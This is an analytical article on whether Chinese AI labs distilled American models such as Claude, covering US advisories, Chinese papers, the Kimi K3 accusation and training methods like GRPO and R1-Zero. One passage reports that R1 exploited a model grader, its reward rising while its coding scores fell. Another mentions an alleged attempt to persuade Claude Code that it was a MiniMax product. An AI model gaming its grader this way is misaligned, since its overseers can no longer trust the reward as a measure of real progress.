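Part of the advisory repeats Anthropic's February report, including the MiniMax switch within 24 hours and the DeepSeek prompts about reasoning. The new material includes the cases against StepFun and Z.ai and the claim that particular American models helped to train particular Chinese ones. That claim matters most because it concerns what the labs did with the answers. The agencies may know this from intelligence they can't publish, but readers have to take it on trust, and the dates are a problem in DeepSeek's case.

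DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the teacher models that SecureWorld lists for them, only some of the GPT-4 variants existed by then. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all came out later in 2025. DeepSeek updated both models under the same names that year, so the agencies may mean the updated versions. If so, the advisory is mostly evidence about those versions and offers much less evidence about the original ones.

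The same difficulty affects the agencies' claim about training costs. They call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek got through distillation. The figure refers to the original V3. Buying the data would also have cost very little. Even at the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026), a billion tokens would cost $50,000, or less than 1% of $5.6 million. The agencies' point makes more sense if they mean the cost of producing equally good data without a teacher model. They don't estimate that cost, and SecureWorld notes that they rely on DeepSeek's own technical report instead of an independent calculation.

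The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

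SCSP's October report mostly compiles these earlier claims. Its total of 44.8 million Claude exchanges, for example, is the sum of Anthropic's February and June figures. But its chart of ECI scores doesn't fit the official account well. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. So most of the narrowing came before or near the start of the campaigns the agencies describe, and the gap widened during them. Labs may have been copying earlier without anyone recording it, and American companies may have sped up in 2025. Still, anyone who attributes the Chinese catch-up mainly to industrial-scale distillation needs evidence from 2023 and 2024, and the published records contain little from those years.

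### What Chinese researchers have written themselves

Chinese researchers' papers avoid the main weakness of the American records because they are first-hand accounts of the training. A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements.

The clearest example is a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes.

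In work published in April 2025, Alibaba researchers said they had trained models on OpenAI's output. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and then trained smaller Qwen models on them.

Alibaba did not build a flagship model this way in either case. Qwen2.5-72B was a large model for its time, but university researchers did the extra training after Alibaba had released it. Alibaba's paper concerns smaller models. Reuters generally found the same pattern in the documents. Companies wrote software to automate the process and hired specialists to prepare material for small domestic models. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell companies to distill American models.

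We would expect such papers to describe a small model whatever the labs do with their best ones. A company has little reason to publish the recipe for its flagship, and even less to admit breaking a supplier's terms. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that reviewed Chinese papers on distillation for military use, estimates that one to two years pass between the work and its publication, so those papers describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024. It regards them as showing the minimum extent of the practice. The documents prove that Chinese researchers know how to distill American models and that some of them, including Alibaba's, do it openly. For evidence about the flagships, we still have to rely on the American records.

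### Models that call themselves Claude

Users sometimes get a Chinese model to say that it is Claude. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports this of Kimi K2.5. A personal blog post, *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026), puts the rate for Kimi K3 at 15%. Such a rate depends heavily on how the model is asked, in which language, and whether its hidden instructions include its name, so it means little without the details of the test.

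A model has no memory of how its developer trained it, so giving the wrong name doesn't prove that it was trained on another model's answers, though many people treat it as proof. It produces whatever answer its training text makes likely. The web now contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and programmers publish a lot of code and discussion produced with Claude. A model trained on those pages may learn that "Claude" is a common answer to "Who are you?" Developers usually correct this by training on examples with the right name, but that doesn't always work. In December 2023, users found that Google's Gemini Pro, when questioned in Chinese, sometimes called itself Wenxin, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu.

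How far such a slip should move anyone depends on how much more often it happens with deliberate copying than without:

odds after the slip = odds before × P(slip | copying) / P(slip | no copying)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of models trained on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves by the wrong name, as do 40% of models that only picked up Claude's writing from the web. Seeing a model do this would then multiply the odds of deliberate copying by 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability to 60%. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if the model called itself Claude far more often than ChatGPT, because the web probably contains more of ChatGPT's writing.

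Copying is also possible when a model identifies itself correctly, since a lab that copies deliberately can delete the original model's name from the data. The September advisory accuses MiniMax of trying to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. One possible reason is that answers collected this way would already contain MiniMax's name.

### DeepSeek's account of R1

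DeepSeek is the only accused lab that has described its training in detail in a peer-reviewed journal. Its researchers wrote in a September 2025 Nature paper on R1 that they had pretrained V3, the model R1 was built on, on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. The researchers said they had not deliberately added such material in the final phase of pretraining. They also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

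Two facts make the second statement more plausible. V3's pretraining text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and OpenAI hid that model's reasoning from users. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Nature that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce R1's method suggested it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

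DeepSeek's account is narrower than a blanket denial, which would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek employees. The account covers the original R1 and discusses OpenAI, but it doesn't address the Claude exchanges that Anthropic reported five months later or the models DeepSeek has released since. DeepSeek could have trained R1 as it says and still have collected American models' answers for later models.

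### The accusation against Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote on X that the company had secretly distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He also accused it of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's answers.

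The best-known reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, rather than the company. Xian wrote on X that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness World Record by training a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen reports the post along with the outside experts' objections.

Xian's starting date is the one most favorable to Moonshot. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began offering Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 37 days before K3's launch on July 16. The US government then placed export controls on the model, and access stopped. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Sources that give July 1 as the release date are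 describing Fable's return. Moonshot therefore had 15 days in July, plus the days in June before the suspension, to use Fable before K3's launch.

Even 37 days is far too short to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like K3 from scratch. Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before Fable existed as a product, so if Kratsios meant that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, he was wrong.

Fable's answers could still have made a smaller contribution to K3. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, a company could collect 9.6 million exchanges in 15 days. Supervised fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, so Moonshot could have added a round of it on Fable's answers shortly before the launch. That would have left little time for the reinforcement learning that normally follows or for testing the result. The extra round might have improved K3's coding or style, but it can't account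 for most of the model's knowledge.

The timing argument also doesn't rule out training on older Claude models. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, five months before K3 came out. The September advisory lists 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used for K2 and K3, and most of them were available long before Fable. If K3 was trained on American models' answers, they more likely came from those older models. Xian's joke answers Kratsios's accusation, but a broader one would have been harder to dismiss.

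Other researchers doubted the charge for reasons besides the dates. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert wrote that if distillation of closed American models contributed, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". He sees K3 as the product of a lab scaling up known ingredients, including data, algorithms, architecture and the environments in which agents practice. But he was judging from the finished model and hadn't seen Moonshot's training data. Some of the experts Shen quotes objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Their argument is against calling distillation theft, and it would apply even if Moonshot had trained on the output of all 18 models.

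The US agencies repeated the claim about Fable in September, after seven weeks of criticism. Present evidence makes it quite likely that Moonshot collected answers from Claude, and plausible that some of them went into K3, but the specific claim about Fable rests on the government's word.

### The Chinese government's reply

The Chinese government first responded directly to the K3 accusation on July 27, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the American accusations had no legal backing and amounted to a double standard. Like Xian, the ministry relied on the "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases. It also cited Chinese success in front-end coding, which is not evidence for or against copying.

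In its statement, the ministry says that Washington has no proof and that Chinese companies have done years of basic research. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read the statement as a flat denial that Chinese companies distill American models, but the ministry never says that no Chinese lab trained on American models' answers. That claim would be hard to defend, because Alibaba's own researchers have published a paper saying that they trained on such answers.

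The ministry also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It named none, but Thinking Machines, for example, trained Inkling partly on Kimi K2.5's answers. Moonshot publishes that model for others to build on, so this differs from taking Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms.

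## How much capability can training on another model's answers give?

Training on a stronger model's answers can pass on a particular skill quickly and cheaply if the student model already has most of the knowledge that skill requires. It improves broad ability much less. In the best-documented experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. But DeepSeek had already trained its own large model to nearly R1's score without any example solutions, using about $200,000 of computing time. Learning from a stronger model therefore saves a great deal of effort when training a small model, but somewhat less for a lab that can train a large one.

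### From answers to training data

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure. The developer starts with questions whose correct answers are known. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer to each one, and the developer throws away every example with a wrong answer. The student then trains on the rest, minimising

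L = −Σ log *P*(reasoning, answer | question)

where *P* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. Writing good questions is often harder than getting the answers, according to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

Researchers call this hard distillation, because the student is trained only on the words the teacher wrote. In the classical method, the loss for each token is −Σ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over the whole vocabulary, where *q* and *p* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *v*. Hard distillation replaces that sum with −log *p*(*v*) for the token the teacher wrote. The two losses are equal on average if the teacher samples from its full distribution, so a student can learn the same information from text, but it needs many more examples. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, a student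 that learns only from text would need about 650 samples of the same sentence to estimate the teacher's 7% for "Sydney" with a standard error of one percentage point.

A paid interface doesn't supply *q*. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out a second obstacle, which is that models from different families cut text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up even when both models are open. The loss probably matters little in practice, because the most successful published case of distillation used text alone. (Epoch AI describes that case, the R1 experiment, as using the teacher's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples.)

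### What students have gained in experiments

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters missed their errors. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training a model on about 6,000 questions and answers about Wikipedia facts, all written by ChatGPT, brought it close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions.

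The 2023 study predates reasoning models, and its data was mostly answers without the working behind them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used much richer data. They trained six open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of which were worked reasoning from R1's own training pipeline. They made two or three passes through the examples and used no reinforcement learning. AIME, in the first column, is a difficult American school mathematics competition.

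| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

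The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on the science questions. In competition mathematics, it helps to try an approach, check it and go back if it fails, and models can learn to do this well from written examples. Science questions also require facts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store relatively few. The two smallest Qwen students had a further advantage in mathematics because they started from versions that Alibaba had already specialised in the subject.

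A student model that starts out weaker gains less from this training. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from the R1 experiment. The Llama model scored about 57% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with its teacher's 87%. On the harder MATH problems it scored only 15%, compared with the teacher's 62%. In the R1 experiment, a Qwen student half the Llama model's size scored 84% on a selection of the same kind of problems. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a student's earlier training matters more than its size. *The Distillation Game* also found that students gained some ability from the short summaries that commercial models show in place of their full reasoning, so hiding the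 reasoning makes copying less useful but doesn't prevent it.

Unlike either group of students, Chinese labs' models in 2026 are already strong. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested a closer case. They took Qwen models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already fine-tuned, and trained them further on other models' solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the students got worse. The researchers then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Distillation consistently helped on 10 or 11 of these, depending on the pair of teachers.

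This fits Lambert's view that distillation is most useful when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. Where a Chinese model is only a little behind, the American model's answers may add nothing, and the lab could even make its model worse by training on them carelessly.

The most capable model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two open collections of reasoning examples, have found it very hard to switch to the most capable models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that a much stronger teacher usually does give better results, mainly because it answers more questions correctly and so leaves more examples to train on. Under either finding, a lab could still do quite well with last year's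 American model or a good open-weight one.

### How many tokens does it take?

R1's examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming at least ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. The table compares these amounts with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, the base model for R1.

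| Text | Tokens | Share of V3's pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Largest set in the 2023 imitation study | 0.15 billion | 0.001% |
| R1's examples | 4.3 billion | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model | 20 billion | 0.14% |
| MiniMax's possible haul from Claude | 100 billion | 0.7% |
| V3's pretraining text | 14,800 billion | 100% |

By this measure, MiniMax had far more data than it needed to teach its model a skill such as coding with tools. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together had 150 to 400 billion tokens, and says that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But the estimates may count a lot of text more than once. An agent usually sends the whole conversation with each new request, so most of the tokens in one exchange can be repeated from the exchange before it. If nine-tenths of MiniMax's 100 billion tokens were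 repeats, the remaining 10 billion would still be more than twice the size of R1's set.

The effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges is harder to judge. Lambert expects it to have been negligible, but the number of exchanges alone doesn't show that. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumes for the other two labs, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the amount that transformed the small Qwen models. The true total is probably lower, because much of DeepSeek's traffic consisted of requests for Claude to grade answers, and grades are short.

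None of the labs could have copied a whole model by training on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT in all areas would take a dataset much closer in size to those used for pretraining. Reaching 14.8 trillion tokens would take 148 campaigns the size of MiniMax's.

### What the savings do to a tenfold gap

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. The R1 experiment gives very different estimates depending on the test. To match the students' scores without a teacher, a model would need several times more pretraining compute for the science questions and at least hundreds of times more for MATH. Epoch therefore looked for cases in which a model kept most of its ability across many subjects. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's "mini"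 models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from but only slightly worse on many tests, and human voters preferred the full GPT-5 to its mini version only 56% of the time. Epoch describes this evidence as patchy and guesses that distillation saves "several-fold".

Epoch compares this saving with a compute gap of about ten to one between leading American labs and their poorer rivals. A twofold saving would reduce the gap to five to one, and a fivefold saving would reduce it to two to one. Even Olmo's sixfold figure, which Epoch treats as an upper bound because other improvements contributed to it, would leave a gap of about 1.7 to one.

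The remaining gap is probably larger than this, because the saving applies to only part of a lab's work. If distillation makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times cheaper, the overall saving is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If training on another model's answers cuts the compute needed for half of a lab's work to a fifth, the lab's total compute needs fall by a factor of only about 1.7, and a tenfold compute gap shrinks to sixfold. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, and another model's answers can replace some but not most of those. American labs also distill their own models, including unreleased ones, and any compute this saves them widens the gap again.

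Interconnects does mention an advantage for labs that can't buy enough chips. The teacher's answers are computed in the teacher's data centers, so these labs are in effect renting chips with every request. For a company with more money than chips, that may be worth more than the savings in training. It still doesn't help with the stage that uses the most computing power after pretraining.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts

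Distillation helps at the start of post-training, but much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This is the main reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the Chinese labs' progress. Lambert argues that distillation mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, because imitation then accounted for a larger share of what a model gained after pretraining. Now, he says, after training a model on a first set of example answers, a lab still has "A TON of work" to do before it performs like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

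Published recipes support this description. According to Interconnects, after pretraining GLM-5, Z.ai put it through supervised fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent work and general behavior. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that distillation is a small part of the training process. But a short stage can have a large effect. The models trained on R1's answers made all their gains in two or three passes through 4.3 billion tokens.

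DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why another model's answers fit this stage badly. The model attempts the same question 16 times, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also rewards the correct format.) The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

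*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The failures are useful because they are mistakes made by the model being trained, whereas a teacher's answers contain the teacher's mistakes, or none if the developer has filtered them out.

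The math of GRPO also makes it hard to use another model's answers. GRPO multiplies each attempt's score by a ratio, which is the probability the model now gives the attempt divided by the probability the attempt had when it was written. For the model's own recent attempts, the ratio stays close to 1. For text from Claude or GPT, the lab doesn't know the original probability. Even if it did, the ratio could be tiny. If the student gave each token 90% of the probability that the teacher gave it, the ratio over 1,000 tokens would be 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, and a correct answer from the teacher would have almost no effect on training. The lab can still train on that answer, but only by going back to supervised fine-tuning.

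A newer technique, on-policy distillation, does use a teacher at this stage. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists it as one of three forms of distillation in use this year, and Lambert says post-training increasingly depends on it. The technique needs the teacher's probabilities, so a lab can use its own specialised models or open-weight ones as teachers, but not a closed American model behind an ordinary API.

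### R1-Zero, a model that learned without examples

DeepSeek has tested whether a lab can do without cold-start data. Before building R1, its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained V3 model, with no example solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, in which it made about 5.3 million attempts at problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. Although nobody had shown it how, the model began to write longer solutions and to check and revise its own work.

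This worked because of the model's starting score. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so most groups of attempts at such problems include a correct answer to reward. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek had tried the same method on two of its smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved on AIME.

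R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same solution and was hard to read. DeepSeek then built R1 with cold-start data and several more stages of training.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
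| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general questions) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made little difference or did some harm in mathematics and science, but they helped a great deal with following instructions and practical programming, where a simple check on the final answer is a less useful guide.

The cold-start data for R1 came largely from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had also built. DeepSeek's researchers collected several thousand questions, had R1-Zero attempt each one repeatedly, and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style, V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

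Across R1's intermediate versions, the largest single gain on AIME came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The pretrained model scored 15.6%. Imitating a few thousand cold-start examples raised the score to 59.0%, and the next round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%. But the reasoning in those examples was itself discovered by R1-Zero through reinforcement learning. A lab that got such examples from an American model could make the same gain without first training a model like R1-Zero.

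For mathematics and coding in early 2025, reinforcement learning was a cheap alternative to copying a teacher's reasoning for a company that already had a model like V3. According to DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero's training run lasted a little over eight days and used 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes, that cost $202,000, less than 4% of the reported cost of training V3. These figures leave out failed experiments and salaries, and labs now run reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

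R1-Zero is an imperfect test because V3's pretraining text contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the text also contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, which helped the model produce plausible solutions that could be rewarded during reinforcement learning. To check how much this mattered, they repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. That base model therefore can't have learned from the OpenAI model's reasoning, though it may have seen ordinary answers from GPT-4. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The gain was much smaller than the one V3 made with the same method.

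In a second case, from the United States, Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation from any other company's model, and reports 97.0% on AIME 2025, where R1 had scored 75%. Microsoft first trained three specialised versions with reinforcement learning, then combined them by fine-tuning a single model on their solutions, much as DeepSeek had used R1-Zero. By 2026 the web contained a lot of published AI reasoning, which would be hard to remove completely from the training text. Microsoft also has far more computing power than any Chinese start-up. Its result shows that a lab can reach this level of reasoning without distilling another company's model, but not how much harder that would be for a lab with fewer resources.

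### What a teacher still offers

A small model can gain much more from training on a stronger model's answers than from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher model, and the result scored 47.0% on AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after training on examples from R1, DeepSeek's own larger model. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. A lab with a strong large model can use it to train its own small ones, so training on another lab's answers helps most at companies that don't have such a model yet.

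Cold-start data also makes training more stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it sets the format of the model's reasoning and prevents repetitive loops. The favorable calculation for R1-Zero also depends on its starting score of 15.6%. On a task that takes an agent hours and needs hundreds of correct steps, an untrained model may succeed so rarely that learning from its own samples would take a great deal of compute. A few thousand successful examples from Claude could save months on such tasks. The Chinese requests that Anthropic recorded concentrated on this kind of work.

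Defenders of the American position can also argue that a teacher model is useful as a grader, and DeepSeek's experience supports this. When DeepSeek used a model to score how helpful R1's replies were, R1 learned to exploit the grader, and its score on programming problems fell while the reward kept rising. DeepSeek limited this kind of training to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A stronger grader should be harder to exploit, which matters for writing and most research because no automatic check exists for them.

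A large company could afford the strongest graders for a run the size of R1-Zero's, though Lambert considers their cost prohibitive. If Fable wrote a 500-token verdict on each of 5.3 million attempts, the output would cost about $133,000 at Anthropic's price. Reading the attempts, which are much longer than the verdicts, would add considerably to that, and the total would probably exceed what DeepSeek spent on chips for the whole run. Lambert's stronger objection is that reinforcement learning needs a fast, steady stream of grades, which is hard to get from requests scattered over many fraudulent accounts. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was more likely running a small experiment or preparing a grader of its own.

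Teachers can also help build the training tasks by writing problems or the tests that check solutions. A lab's own older model may be good enough for that. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 competition programming problems without their original tests and had its earlier model, V2.5, write programs to generate new tests. The researchers kept only the tests that accepted correct solutions and caught faulty ones.

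A follower also benefits from knowing which goals are within reach, even without training on another model's answers. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once somebody had done it. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and from only a general description. American companies can't remove this advantage by closing accounts, because announcing a product is enough to show that it can be built.

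### Can a student pass its teacher?

Training a student model only to imitate its teacher doesn't push it past the teacher, because its loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's behavior exactly. None of R1's six students beat R1 on any of the tests DeepSeek reported. But DeepSeek deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the students' training, and expected that adding it would improve them substantially.

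Filtering a teacher's answers slightly raises the limit that the teacher's ability sets on the student. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and the developer discards the failures, the student learns only from correct answers. A model can also solve more problems over repeated attempts than it does on an average attempt. R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME problems but solved 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts. Even the 7-billion-parameter student, which averaged 55.5%, reached 83.3% when it answered each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted. Reinforcement learning trains a model to give those better answers routinely, without the original teacher.

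R1 itself outperformed V3, a model that had helped produce its training data. V3 rewrote much of R1's cold-start data and supplied many of its examples for other subjects, yet R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against V3's 39.2%. V3's limits didn't hold R1 back because V3 polished the solutions without having to find them. A Chinese lab could likewise use Claude to produce the initial training data or to polish solutions, and end up with a model that beats Claude on tasks where the lab can check the results. Where it has no reliable check, the lab has to trust either Claude's judgement or its own annotators, and surpassing Claude gets much harder.

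Kevin Xu, quoted by Lambert in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, suggests a less direct limit, which is that Chinese companies that depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they would need to take an outright lead. The published recipes for R1, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because all three labs run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. A lab that wants to lead would also have to choose goals without knowing that anyone can reach them. R1-Zero is not evidence that DeepSeek can do this, because DeepSeek published it in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown that models could learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

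## What have Chinese labs invented themselves?

Chinese labs have published several methods that labs elsewhere now use. Most of these methods make existing kinds of models cheaper to train or run. DeepSeek's V4, for example, needs a tenth as much working memory as its predecessor to handle a million tokens. DeepSeek could not have learned this by training on American models' answers, because a model's text doesn't reveal how its developer built it. No Chinese lab has yet produced a change as large as the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, or the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024.

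### DeepSeek's smaller memory

When a language model writes a token, the attention mechanism compares it with every earlier token in the conversation. To avoid repeating work, each layer stores a key (numbers used in the comparison) and a value (information to pass on) for every token. This store, called the KV cache, grows as the conversation gets longer, and every user needs a separate one.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in 2024. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains that this method stores a compressed summary of each token's key and value. A learned matrix produces the summary by shrinking the model's internal representation of the token, and other learned matrices recover the key and value from it. Z.ai uses the method too. In its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), the summary has 576 numbers for each token in each layer, while grouped-query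 attention, a common method from Google, stores 2,048. At two bytes per number and 80 layers, a 200,000-token conversation would take about 18 GB instead of 66 GB. An Nvidia H800 chip has 80 GB of memory, so it could hold four such conversations instead of one, not counting the space the model itself needs.

In exchange, the chip does more arithmetic while the model is writing, because each comparison involves 576 numbers instead of 128. Z.ai notes that DeepSeek chose the number of parallel comparisons in V3 to suit the H800, a chip Nvidia had modified to comply with American export rules. Z.ai cut that number by a third for other hardware. It found that latent attention scored 48.9 on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 53.3 for grouped-query attention. A change to the training method raised latent attention's score to 51.8. Z.ai describes the two methods as matched after this change,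 although latent attention still scored slightly lower on three of the four tests.

DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in September 2025, reduces the computation that attention requires. A small network called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token conversation. The indexer still has to process every earlier token, and Z.ai says the method reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 overall. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to the method with 20 billion tokens of extra training, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion for its own model, which suggests that Chinese labs save a lot of training by building on one another's published work.

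V4 combines two kinds of compression. Some layers use compressed sparse attention, which merges every few tokens into one entry and then uses only the most relevant entries. Others merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much KV cache. DeepSeek had already revised the design by September, when *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model in which 38 of the 40 layers use a second version of compressed sparse attention.

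### GRPO, and why Z.ai moved on from it

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, also uses less memory than the usual method before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and rewards the main model for doing better than predicted. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the value model roughly doubles the memory needed for training. GRPO doesn't need a value model because it compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task.

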